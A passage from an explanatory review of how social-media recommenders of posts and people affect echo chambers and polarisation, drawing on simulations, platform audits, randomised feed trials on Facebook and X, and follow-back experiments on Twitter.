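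Without reposting, populations that segregated first almost always reached consensus eventually, but with reposting many of them stayed split. Zhao and colleagues think that reposts trap groups of slow-moving users in separate local agreements. They also found that, among the populations that segregated first, opinion-based recommendation led to 7 per cent more closed triangles of mutual acquaintances than the shared-contacts recommender did, even though the shared-contacts recommender is built to close triangles.

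Follow lists could already be narrow while the population still held a full range of views, so measuring only opinions would miss the early narrowing. If real users change their minds as slowly as the users in these runs, a platform that waits for opinions to polarise before changing its recommender might act too late.

At one group of settings, the shared-contacts recommender produced 60 per cent more closed triangles than random recommendation, but the other measures hardly differed. In this model, the final state seems to depend mostly on the users' tolerance and unfollowing, and less on the choice of recommender.

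### What happens with random suggestions

In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, random suggestions prevent the population from splitting. Each person's contacts become a rough sample of the whole population, so everyone feels about the same pull and no separate camps can form. But because agreement pushes people towards the extremes, any slight lean in the starting opinions grows until everyone is near one end of the scale, with either end equally likely.

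This would be a success by a measure of polarisation, which is zero when everyone agrees. But it is the worst possible result for the range of views people encounter, because each user's opinion distance is also zero and no recommender has any dissenting views left to suggest. Dantas Franco and colleagues don't recommend random suggestions, since they doubt that platforms would adopt something so unhelpful to users.

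Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, used a similar opinion rule and got the same one-sided outcome from random contact among 1,000 people. They attribute this to the most active people pulling everyone else towards their side. When they had people sometimes seek out opponents, the echo chambers remained, and in many runs the population became one-sided or even more polarised.

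What did work was adding a term directly to each person's opinion at every step. Their "random dynamical nudge" is

D × √n × (the average opinion of n randomly chosen people − the average opinion of everyone)

where D is the strength. With samples of 30 people, two camps merged into one group centred on neutral. Each person had to have their own sample, because a single sample for everyone pulled the whole population towards one point. When Currin and colleagues switched the nudge off, the camps soon returned. The nudge also pushed the most extreme people further out, and at high strengths it increased the number of people with strong opinions.

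Currin and colleagues describe this nudge as showing people a random sample of their peers' opinions, but the formula doesn't fit that description well because it leaves out the person's own opinion. Suppose the population averages 0 and a man at 3 receives a sample that averages 0.1. The nudge pushes him up the scale, away from the sample's average. Over many samples the pushes average out to zero, so the nudge behaves like random noise. Currin and colleagues had first tried pure noise, unconnected with anyone's opinion, and that also dissolved the camps. The √n in the formula offsets the smaller variation between the averages of larger samples, which would explain why sample size made almost no difference.

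In the simulation, camps broke up when something jolted everyone's opinions hard enough and often enough. This is weak evidence for suggesting random people on a platform, because a suggested stranger doesn't jolt everyone's opinions that way. A single random opinion per person also broke up camps, but only if it had at least as much influence as ordinary social contact.

Two other models are more encouraging. Santos and colleagues also simulated a population in which some people move towards their opponents and others move away. In that simulation, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions. Random suggestions from a large pool make roughly this kind of connection, because most strangers share no contacts with the user. *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges* (2022) tested a "network nudge" in a model that normally forms many echo chambers.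 A nudge with a probability of only 0.002 drew opinions to a moderate value and left the network well connected. Unlike the rule of Currin and colleagues, that model pulls people back towards their starting opinions, which may be why mixing didn't send everyone to one extreme.

Zhao and colleagues' model is the least favourable to random suggestions. They ran 100 simulations with random recommendation, varying people's tolerance, meaning how far a view could be from their own before they ignored it. At a tolerance of about 0.4, the population typically split into two camps.

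The unfollowing rule explains why networks narrow even when recommendations are random. At a tolerance of 0.45, about 40 per cent of randomly paired users start out close enough in opinion to influence each other, so a typical user initially follows 6 people they can agree with and 9 they can't. If the user drops one disagreeing account about every 20 steps, all 9 will be gone after about 180 steps, even if nobody's opinion changes. Random recommendation doesn't slow this down much, because 10 random posts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one from somebody the user can agree with, and the user follows that person.

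Currin and colleagues found the same in another bounded-confidence model with unfollowing, which they used as a second test of their nudge. People in this model replaced dropped contacts with random ones, a rule the researchers chose because echo chambers had formed most slowly under it in earlier work. Without the nudge, the model still consistently produced at least two camps. The nudge could prevent camps from forming, but undoing existing ones took much longer, if it worked at all.

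The Dantas Franco model ends in consensus and Zhao's in a split because people in the two models treat those who disagree with them differently. In the Dantas Franco model, people accept every suggestion, drop contacts regardless of opinion and respond to all their contacts. In Zhao's, people ignore distant views and gradually remove the people who hold them.

Blex and Yasseri (2020) make a stronger claim in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, that no amount of intervention can help. They adapt Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which mild preferences for similar neighbours produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Each person belongs to one of two fixed types. At each step people form a new tie, and the more ties they have to the other type, the more likely they are to choose their own. They also lose ties, though older ones are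 more likely to last. Blex and Yasseri conclude that ties between the types eventually disappear, and that replacing similar ties with dissimilar ones can't prevent this at any level and barely slows it.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the stated rule. The chance of choosing one's own type rises with the share of unlike ties, so it falls as unlike ties become rare. The square root is one function that meets the stated conditions. If 4 per cent of a woman's ties are to the other type, the chance that her next tie is to her own type is √0.04, or 20 per cent, so she would mostly add people unlike her. If both kinds of tie lasted equally long, the mix would settle at about 38 per cent unlike ties. The result about intervention builds on the same theorem, so it is not a good reason to give up on random suggestions. Zhao's model is a better reason, provided that real users drop people for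 disagreeing with them about as readily as the model's users do.

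## How to tell the algorithm's effect from people's own choices

In a simulation, a researcher can change the recommender without changing how users behave. On a real platform, recommendations and users' choices affect each other, so a researcher can't tell from Nadia's list of 35 allies and 5 opponents how many allies she would have found by herself.

Researchers have mainly used four methods to separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices. Some compare the posts available to users with those the platform showed and those the users clicked. Some compare a network just before and just after a recommender launched. Others run audit accounts, automated accounts that follow fixed rules and record what the platform offers them. A few have switched an algorithm on or off for randomly chosen users.

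### Available, shown and clicked

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, traced news stories from friends' posts to users' clicks. All three worked for Facebook, and they studied 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles. They selected 226,000 stories on subjects like politics and world affairs that at least 20 of these users had shared, and rated each story by the average politics of the people who shared it. Over six months from July 2014, friends' posts gave users 3.8 billion chances to see one of these stories. The feed displayed a story on 903 million of those occasions, and users clicked 59 million times.

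The share of cross-cutting stories, meaning those that appealed mainly to the other side, fell at every stage:

| | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The first two rows are Bakshy and colleagues' figures. The other two are rough calculations from the reductions they report. The feed was less likely to show people a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Liberals were then 6 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story, and conservatives 17 per cent. A summary printed with the paper in *Science* gives the effect of ranking as roughly 15 per cent, but the paper's own figures of 5 and 8 per cent are the ones to use.

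Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. Conservatives' choices about what to click are enough to support this. For liberals, the algorithm reduced exposure slightly more than their clicking choices did, so the conclusion holds only if their friend lists also count as their own choice.

Comparing the range of views among a user's friends with the range left after feed ranking can show where it shrinks, but the stages don't divide neatly into the algorithm's part and the user's. A user's friend network only partly reflects their choice of views, because most Facebook ties come from school, family and work, where people rarely pick each other for their politics, and Facebook also suggests friends. The ranking partly reflects the user's choices too, because it takes account of which websites they have clicked on before.

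Newer data have superseded some of these results. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) made a similar comparison for 208 million US users around the 2020 election. The news that liberals and conservatives saw differed more than the news available to them, and the news they engaged with differed more still. In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, David Lazer, who co-led the work, attributed much of the segregation to pages and groups, and less to contact between users. The 2015 study counted only stories that friends had shared, so it would have missed much of this segregation.

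### Before and after a launch

Twitter launched "Who to follow" on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. People's taste in contacts doesn't change that fast, so a sudden jump in new follows then probably came from the recommender. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after it and found that new follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day.

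Counting clicks on the recommender's "Follow" button would have given a less reliable answer. Some users who clicked would have found the account anyway, and others saw a suggestion and followed the account later without using that button.

The launch also changed the kind of ties people formed, though not by much:

| New follows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between people who already shared a contact | 72% | 75% |
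| Eventually returned by the other person | 38% | 36% |
| Going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |

Nearly three quarters of new follows already closed a triangle before Twitter suggested anyone. The recommender increased that share, and it favoured candidates with many shared contacts, which raised the median number of triangles closed per new follow from five to seven.

The larger effect was on popularity. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50 per cent faster after the launch, while accounts with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15 per cent faster. Su and colleagues explain this partly through the way friend-of-friend suggestion works. They model it as a walk of two random steps, from the user to someone they follow and from there to someone that person follows. In a network whose ties are random apart from each account's number of followers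 and follows, the result is approximately

chance of suggesting account j = followers of j / all follow ties in the network

An account with 50,000 followers in a network of 10 million ties would receive about 0.5 per cent of all suggestions.

This formula doesn't include the user who receives the suggestion, so in a network with random connections, friend-of-friend suggestion would offer everyone the same popular accounts, whatever their views. It favours like-minded people only because real networks are already clustered.

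Suggesting accounts in proportion to their followers would speed up large accounts' growth more than small accounts', because large accounts naturally grow at a lower percentage rate. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1 per cent a day, and accounts with a few hundred grew by about 0.3 per cent. If the recommender adds 0.05 percentage points to both, the large account grows 50 per cent faster and the small one 17 per cent faster. In data from October 2015, users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion if it was for one of the most popular accounts.

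Su and colleagues did not measure anyone's views. More follows to famous accounts might narrow the range of views people encounter if they follow famous people on their own side, or widen it if they all follow the same ones. The method also can't show whether the recommender created ties or only made them form a few months sooner. The data contain only ties that still existed in August 2011, which usefully excludes suggestions that people accepted and soon dropped.

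Twitter changed the recommender afterwards. By 2015, it suggested the most popular accounts less often per follower than other accounts, probably because Twitter had adjusted it to increase diversity. The 2010 figures are good evidence of the effect of introducing a friend-of-friend recommender, but not of what X suggests today.

### Audit accounts on YouTube

Researchers outside a platform usually have neither a launch date nor the platform's data, so they create audit accounts. Because they control how the accounts behave, differences in what the accounts are offered come from the platform or from chance.

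Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 automated accounts. Each account first watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow up to 20 "up next" suggestions in a row.

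For accounts trained on very-left videos, 77 per cent of the top homepage suggestions were left or very left, and 16 per cent were from the right. For accounts trained on very-right videos, 82 per cent were from the right and 8 per cent from the left. Across all eight suggestions that a visitor sees before scrolling, the like-minded share fell to 57 per cent for the left-trained accounts and 69 per cent for the right-trained ones.

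Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the comparison. The very-left accounts had watched only very-left videos, so YouTube offered them a wider range than they had watched. But its selection was much more left-wing than the one it offered accounts trained on centrist videos, so personalisation narrowed what the very-left accounts saw compared with a less personalised homepage.

The feedback loop was weaker than one might expect from the homepage results. As the very-right accounts followed the trail of suggestions, the share of very-right videos rose by 37 per cent, but there was no lasting increase in very-left videos for the very-left accounts. The like-minded videos became only slightly more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right, on a scale from −1 to 1. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise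 problematic made up 1.2 per cent of suggestions at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. About 36 per cent of the accounts were offered at least one of these channels.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether YouTube favours like-minded or extreme videos. Haroon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method. Some audits used accounts without a watch history, so the algorithm had no data for personalising its suggestions. Studies of real users' viewing couldn't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the users' own decisions.

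The trained accounts fall between the two, but they accepted every "up next" video, which real viewers don't. *Auditing the audits* (2024), a study of how an audit's design affects its results, cites research by Hosseinmardi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues that used real browsing records. In those records, YouTube's recommender was not the main reason people watched extreme videos. Haroon and colleagues measured what YouTube offers, while the browsing records show what viewers watched and how they got there, so the findings don't contradict each other.

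### The audit of "Who to follow"

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, audited Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions during the 2022 US midterm elections. Until then, evidence on people recommenders had been limited to simulations and studies of network structure. The team created 20 Twitter accounts, four for each of five closely contested Senate races. In each race, two accounts began by following the Republican candidate and two the Democrat. The accounts had blank profiles and never posted, liked or replied.

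One account in each pair then grew its network through the recommender. Twice a day, it followed everyone in the "Who to follow" box except paid suggestions, then refreshed the page and did so again, which added four to six accounts each time. The other account grew its network through retweets. Twice a day, a program collected the 200 most recent tweets from the accounts it followed and listed everyone those accounts had retweeted. The account then followed six people from the list, chosen at random but favouring those who appeared most often.

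For comparison, Duskin and colleagues sampled 100 real users from each candidate's 2,000 most recent followers, and 928 remained after some accounts were deleted, suspended or made private. Each audit account stopped adding follows once it followed as many accounts as the median real follower of its candidate. This took three to eight weeks, starting on 21 September.

To label the accounts in these networks, the researchers identified 6,721 political influencers from a separate collection of election tweets. They labelled an account left- or right-leaning if at least 80 per cent of its retweets of those influencers were of influencers on that side. They labelled everyone else neutral, including people who never retweeted politics.

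The recommender built more tightly connected networks than retweets did. Among the accounts followed by recommender-grown accounts, the density of ties was 0.18 for Democratic starts and 0.19 for Republican ones, compared with 0.07 and 0.13 in the networks grown by retweets. People in the recommender-grown networks also returned each other's follows more often, at 77 and 72 per cent compared with 61 per cent for both retweet groups. By structure alone, the recommender-grown networks look like the stronger echo chambers.

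The political labels point the other way. The table gives the average share of followed accounts on the starting candidate's side, the E-I index in the paper, and the index that the share implies if neutral accounts count as external (1 − 2H, as explained earlier):

| Start and method | Own-side share | Reported E-I | Implied E-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, recommender | 19.6% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
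| Republican, retweets | 78.9% | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Republican, real followers | 42.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Democratic, recommender | 40.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Democratic, retweets | 51.2% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Democratic, real followers | 46.7% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Five of the six figures match, so the index almost certainly counts neutral accounts as external. The figure for the Democratic recommender group doesn't match, but the share and the index may average different sets of accounts. Twitter suspended one of the 20 accounts, and the paper's charts use only four accounts for this group.

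Duskin and colleagues describe a higher E-I index as a greater proportion of cross-party ties, but the index also counts ties to neutral accounts as external. Suppose three right-leaning users each follow 100 accounts, of which 20 are right-leaning. The other 80 are all neutral for the first user, 60 neutral and 20 left-leaning for the second, and all left-leaning for the third. All three have an index of 0.6, even though the first follows no opponents and the third follows mostly opponents. Without the neutral accounts, their indices would be −1, 0 and 0.6.

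A later paper on the same accounts suggests that the Republican recommender accounts mostly resembled the middle case. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) scores each network from −1, if every followed account leans left, to 1, if every one leans right. Of the 18 accounts with usable data, five averaged 0.72, five averaged −0.65, and eight were close to balanced, averaging −0.04. The five high scores probably belong to the five Republican accounts grown by retweets, since all of those ended with a strong right-leaning majority. That would put most of the Republican recommender accounts in the balanced group. About 20 per cent of their contacts leaned right, so a balanced score would mean that about 20 per cent leaned left and 60 per cent were neutral.

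The balanced networks were also less political. Election posts made up 15 per cent of what accounts with these networks saw, compared with 31 per cent for accounts with right-leaning networks. The recommender therefore seems to have balanced the Republican accounts' networks more by adding neutral accounts than by adding Democrats. However, two of the Republican-seeded accounts ended up following more left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones.

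Popularity may be part of the reason. The median account that the recommender suggested to Republican-seeded accounts had about 232,000 followers, compared with 29,000 in the retweet networks. For Democratic-seeded accounts, the figures were 396,000 and 22,000. Accounts with broad audiences are a sensible guess for a new user whose only known interest is one politician, and many such accounts don't post about politics.

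The audit's accounts also started with one contact and accepted every suggestion, whereas real newcomers choose several accounts at the start, then like posts, reply to them and ignore some suggestions. The recommender therefore had very little to learn from, and chance in the first few suggestions could affect the final network. Each group had only four or five accounts, which is enough to trust a gap as large as the one between 20 and 79 per cent, but the gap between 41 and 51 per cent on the Democratic side could easily be due to chance.

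It's also hard to find a baseline for judging whether the recommender narrowed or widened these networks. The retweet rule isn't neutral, because people mostly retweet what they agree with, so it produces networks that are more one-sided than many people would build. The real followers could use "Who to follow" too, so their networks reflect both its suggestions and their own decisions. An account that followed people at random would have provided a neutral baseline, but none of the 20 did.

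Duskin and colleagues conclude that the recommender alone wasn't the key contributor to political echo chambers on Twitter. That is a fair conclusion for new, passive accounts in autumn 2022, but their audit doesn't show what happens to an established user like Nadia, whose contacts and clicks give a recommender much more to copy. X has since changed its algorithms and restricted researchers' access to its data, and the team says nobody could currently repeat the audit.

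### How much an audit depends on its set-up

*Auditing the audits* tested the method itself by simulating Twitter. It trained a model on data from 739 volunteers who had installed a browser add-on that recorded the tweets they saw and liked. The simulation then produced two feeds for 6,363 French accounts, one ranked by predicted likes and retweets and the other by time.

An audit's results changed with the number of accounts its users followed. In the time-ordered feed, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old for users who followed 10 to 100 accounts, but 47 minutes old with a realistic spread of follow-list lengths. In the ranked feed, it was 4.5 to 4.8 hours old in both cases. Audit accounts with short follow lists would therefore make the two feeds look more alike than they are for typical users. About three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, while some earlier audit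 accounts had followed fewer than 60.

The volunteers read a median of 30 tweets per session. The feeds differed more in the first 10 tweets than in the first 50, so an audit that always collects 50 tweets will understate the effect of ranking on people who leave early.

How researchers group the users can change the direction of a result. When the researchers separated users by their politics, the ranked feed mostly favoured whichever side the user was on. Compared with the time-ordered feed, it showed far-left users 42 per cent more tweets from Communist members of the French parliament and 31 per cent fewer from members of the governing centre party. It also showed them more tweets from some far-right members, who shared their hostility to elites. Averaged over all users, the ranked feed showed tweets by far-right members 70 per cent more often than the time-ordered feed did, which looks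 like a bias towards the right.

Because these effects come from a simulation, their size may differ on the real platform. The general lesson is still useful, especially because a platform that feeds users their own side's views could appear neutral or biased towards one side, depending on who is in the sample.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on or off

The most direct test is to turn the algorithm off for some users and leave it on for others. If users are assigned at random, the two groups should not otherwise differ. The choices also come from real people rather than simulated ones.

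The same 18 audit accounts provided a small version of this comparison. For three weeks in November 2022, Duskin and colleagues recorded the first 50 tweets of each account's algorithmic feed and of its chronological feed twice a day. The algorithm moved the average politics of the tweets' authors to the right by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference between having a left-leaning and a right-leaning network was 1.54, about 13 times as large. Duskin and colleagues report that Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who audited the platform during the 2024 presidential election, also found a large effect of the network and a small tilt to the right.

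The 1.54 can't be attributed to users' choices alone, with only the 0.12 left to the algorithm, because about half of these accounts had built their networks entirely from Twitter's own suggestions. Real users' networks may also contain past effects of the algorithm, which a comparison of two feeds on the same day will miss.

A trial on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election has a similar limitation. Researchers working with Meta moved randomly chosen users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and detected no change in their political attitudes. Other researchers differ in how they describe the switch's effect on exposure. Duskin and colleagues write that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained a larger proportion of like-minded sources than the chronological feed. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 Facebook study, points out in his essay *Disaggregating 'Ideological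 Segregation'* that the algorithm reduced *political* content from like-minded sources. Both can be true, since a like-minded friend's holiday photos count as like-minded content but aren't political.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had previously used the algorithm and a quarter had not, so the trial could test the effects of starting and stopping it separately. X had no part in the trial.

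Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. The algorithmic feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3 per cent more.

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, so they saw slightly more from the other side. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. But the algorithm favoured like-minded activists for both groups.

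For systems that recommend people, the most important result is about whom participants followed. The "For you" feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so it introduces people as well as ranking posts. Among participants who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues had follow lists for only 556 people in this part of the trial, so the difference amounts to roughly ten people. It is statistically significant, but its size could easily be noticeably different in another sample.

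The researchers then compared the two groups' chronological feeds. The algorithm doesn't rank these feeds, so any difference between them has to come from the accounts people follow. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm. Before the trial, the groups' feeds hadn't differed in this way.

Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse this. Among participants who had started on the algorithm, about 10 per cent followed a conservative account at the end, whether or not they had switched. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. They collected the follow lists only once, after the trial, so they couldn't see whether anyone kept or dropped a particular account. But the conclusion fits the data, and a trial that only turns an algorithm off would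 miss an effect of this kind.

Opinions followed the same pattern. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events slightly towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other.

The asymmetry may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had left the default in place. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but people who seek out the setting may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. About 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

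These results describe X in mid-2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump. X can change its algorithm at any time, and the algorithm's lean towards conservative content may not apply to other platforms. The finding that a feed ranker can change whom people follow is more likely to last, and it makes Bakshy and colleagues' separation of the effects of friends and ranking harder to defend.

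Trials like this also can't show what would happen if everyone switched, because participants still see posts from people whose own feeds haven't changed. Estimating that requires a model. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted one to Italian Twitter in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, and giving everyone a chronological feed reduced segregation in the model.

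The closest equivalent for people recommenders is an older study at IBM, which Su and colleagues describe. Daly and colleagues divided users of the company's internal social network into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from a different algorithm. The friend-of-friend algorithm again favoured popular people. The study measured clustering, activity and number of contacts, but not the range of views people encountered.

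## Whom to suggest, and whether people accept unlike contacts

If a people recommender can change whom users follow, a platform could use it to widen the range of views they encounter. It could suggest people at random, people who disagree with the user, or people further away in the network than those it usually suggests. These methods need different amounts of information about users, and users accept their suggestions at very different rates.

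### Random suggestions and their pool

Random suggestion needs no information about anyone's views, but it can't offer a wider range of views than the pool contains. If 80 per cent of the pool agrees with a user, about 80 per cent of the people suggested will too, and a set of ten suggestions has an 11 per cent chance of including nobody who disagrees.

The pool that suggestions are drawn from matters more than whether they are random. *Who Follows Whom* (2026), a study of 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records, found that living near each other was the strongest predictor of who followed whom, and that following nearby people leads users to follow people of their own party. Random suggestions from a user's own area would therefore still lean somewhat toward the user's party. A national pool would mostly avoid this, but it would suggest strangers whom the user has little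 reason to follow.

A platform would also have to filter out spam and abandoned accounts, and each filter can change the mix of views among the accounts it suggests. If it kept only accounts that post every day, and most daily posters were on one side, most of the random suggestions would be too.

A variant is to draw suggestions only from people the user doesn't follow. This removes the user's mostly like-minded contacts from the pool, which makes a difference only if the pool is small. Nadia follows 35 people who want the main street closed and 5 who don't. Suppose her platform draws from a neighbourhood of 200 people, including her, with 100 on each side. She doesn't follow 159 of them, and 95 of those are opponents, so about 60 per cent of her suggestions would be opponents. In an evenly split town of 20,000, the figure would be 50.1 per cent. The platform needs only her follow list for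 this, but it should also record whom she has unfollowed so that it doesn't suggest them again.

Random suggestions also reproduce the pool's other characteristics, including its share of people who spread falsehoods. Tommasel and Menczer (2022), in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, tested six systems for recommending people on data from 20,154 Twitter users who had posted about COVID-19 claims in 2020. They counted a user as a spreader if more than half of the user's tweets in the data were about claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

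Spreaders made up 38 per cent of the random suggestions and 37 per cent of those based on similar tweets. They made up only 16 to 20 per cent of suggestions from the other four recommenders, which used popularity, network structure or past interactions. Spreaders were 41 per cent of users in the recommenders' data, so the random suggestions roughly matched their share of users. Most of the most popular users were not spreaders, which helped keep the share of spreaders low in recommenders that favour popular people.

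The random and tweet-based rules also suggested the most varied people, but neither was designed for diversity. One picked people at random, and the other picked people with similar tweets. The study didn't test a recommender designed for diversity, which could also exclude known spreaders, so the result doesn't show that seeking diversity has this drawback.

Tommasel and Menczer then simulated users accepting every suggestion and dropping their oldest contact each time. Spreaders fell to 4 per cent of users under random suggestion, but made up about 37 per cent under the popularity and network-based rules. In this model, a user changes type only when several randomly chosen contacts are all of the other type. If the number were three and 38 per cent of contacts were spreaders, all three would be spreaders about 5 per cent of the time and all three would be non-spreaders about 24 per cent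 of the time, so the minority shrinks. By the same arithmetic, spreaders would increase if they were the majority. By the end of the full data set, 80 per cent of users met the definition of a spreader, so it would be unwise to rely on the fall to 4 per cent.

Research on recommending news, rather than people, also favours variety. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, found that popularity-based and network-based recommenders contributed most to the spread of misinformation. In simulations on two Twitter data sets, *Analyzing the interplay between diversity of news recommendations* found that more diverse recommendations reduced that spread. Random suggestions may therefore introduce people to more users who spread misinformation without leading to more misinformation,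 but the evidence that misinformation would not increase comes from simulations.

### Choosing people for their views

Suggesting people with opposing views puts the most disagreement in front of the user. To do this, the platform must estimate everyone's opinions, and its mistakes matter most when opponents are rare. If 20 per cent of the pool disagrees with a user and a classifier mislabels one person in five in each group, then in every hundred people it correctly labels 16 of the 20 opponents but also labels 16 of the 80 allies as opponents. Half of the people it suggests as opponents would then agree with the user. The platform would also have to keep a record of each user's politics, which many people would dislike.

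Users may also reject the suggestions. Pandey and Sayama (2024), in *Effect of recommending users and opinions on the network connectivity*, simulated a network in which each user was repeatedly shown 20 other users. In three of the four settings they tried, the network broke into clusters whether those 20 were the most similar users or the most different. A suggestion in this model only changes the strength of a tie. When users strongly prefer similar people, a tie to a suggested user with opposing views weakens because those views are too distant.

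In the model, showing users 20 opinions from across the network, instead of 20 people, kept the network connected, even when the opinions were the ones closest to their own. Users change their views in response to the opinions they are shown, but not in response to suggested people. But the clusters' average views also moved closer together, so the better-connected network had less disagreement between clusters.

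A gentler rule is to suggest people who are like the user in other respects but not in opinion. Nadia's platform might suggest a keen cyclist who wants to keep the cars. This gives her a reason to follow someone she disagrees with, but the platform needs data on both her interests and her opinions. It also needs enough people who fit, and there may not be many cyclists in town who want to keep the cars.

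Disagreement makes people feel less close even to a well-chosen match. In *Reducing opinion polarization*, Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021) showed participants a profile of another person that highlighted the non-political things they had in common, then had them read that person's short essay on a contentious political topic. According to Penn Engineering's *To Reduce Political Polarization, Start by Looking Beyond Politics*, reading an opponent's essay reduced people's sense of closeness by much more than reading a like-minded essay increased it.

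The platform could also suggest friends of distant contacts, without knowing anyone's views. A distant contact is someone the user follows but shares few other contacts with, such as a former colleague in another city. In Omar's town, where 80 per cent of each person's contacts were on their own side, a friend of a friend was on the user's side 68 per cent of the time. If distant contacts are evenly split between the sides, that figure falls to 50 per cent for their friends, the same as for a random draw from the town. The user would also have an acquaintance in common with each person suggested.

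That depends on whether distant contacts are more mixed. A former colleague may share few of Nadia's contacts because one of them moved, not because their opinions differ, and then the colleague's friends will probably agree with Nadia too. New users have hardly any distant contacts. The rule would also favour popular accounts, as other friend-of-friend suggestions do, unless the platform corrected for that.

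### Whether people follow back

The closest evidence on whether people accept unlike contacts comes from experiments in which researchers followed real users from accounts they controlled and recorded who followed back. *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment. Its eight accounts looked like ordinary people and had identical descriptions, apart from which US party they favoured and how strongly. The researchers selected users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, classified each user's politics from the websites the user shared, and randomly assigned which account would follow each user.

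In a Twitter experiment, users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14 and 5 per cent. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference, and how strongly partisan the account was made no clear difference. The researchers had planned for the accounts to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter blocked further follows after two days, when the accounts had followed 842. The effect is not easily explained by chance, but its margin of error runs from 5 to 13.5 points.

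Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023), in *Rooting for the same team*, used a similar design to test whether something else in common can make up for political disagreement. During the second half of 2022, when Brazil held a presidential election, their accounts followed about 4,600 politically active Brazilian Twitter users, many of them more than once. Some accounts signalled support for Lula or Bolsonaro, some for a football club, and some for both. Brazilian clubs are a good test because each has many supporters on both political sides. After five days, the researchers counted who had followed back:

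| Account's club | Opposing candidate | No candidate shown | Same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival club | 16.0% | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| No club shown | 16.8% | not tested | 36.8% |
| Same club | 20.3% | 36.3% | 40.8% |

When accounts showed no politics, sharing a club raised the follow-back rate by 13.4 percentage points. Among political opponents, it raised the rate by only 4.3 points. Users were still much more likely to follow back a rival club's supporter who backed their candidate than a supporter of their own club who backed the opposing candidate.

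These results are discouraging for the rule of suggesting people who are alike in everything but opinion, although it would still do somewhat better than suggesting opponents with nothing in common. A platform could mention only the shared interest when it suggests someone. Going by the middle column, this would get more follows, but users would discover the disagreement when they saw the posts, and some would probably unfollow.

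Ajzenman and colleagues also found that when an account showed a candidate but no club, 13 per cent of the candidate's opponents blocked it, compared with 0.7 per cent of the candidate's supporters. Sharing a club helped more here, since opposing politics raised blocking by 7.9 percentage points when the club was the same and by 13.5 points when the clubs were rivals. Blocks are probably less of a problem for a people recommender, because these accounts had followed the users before being blocked, which a suggested person would not have done.

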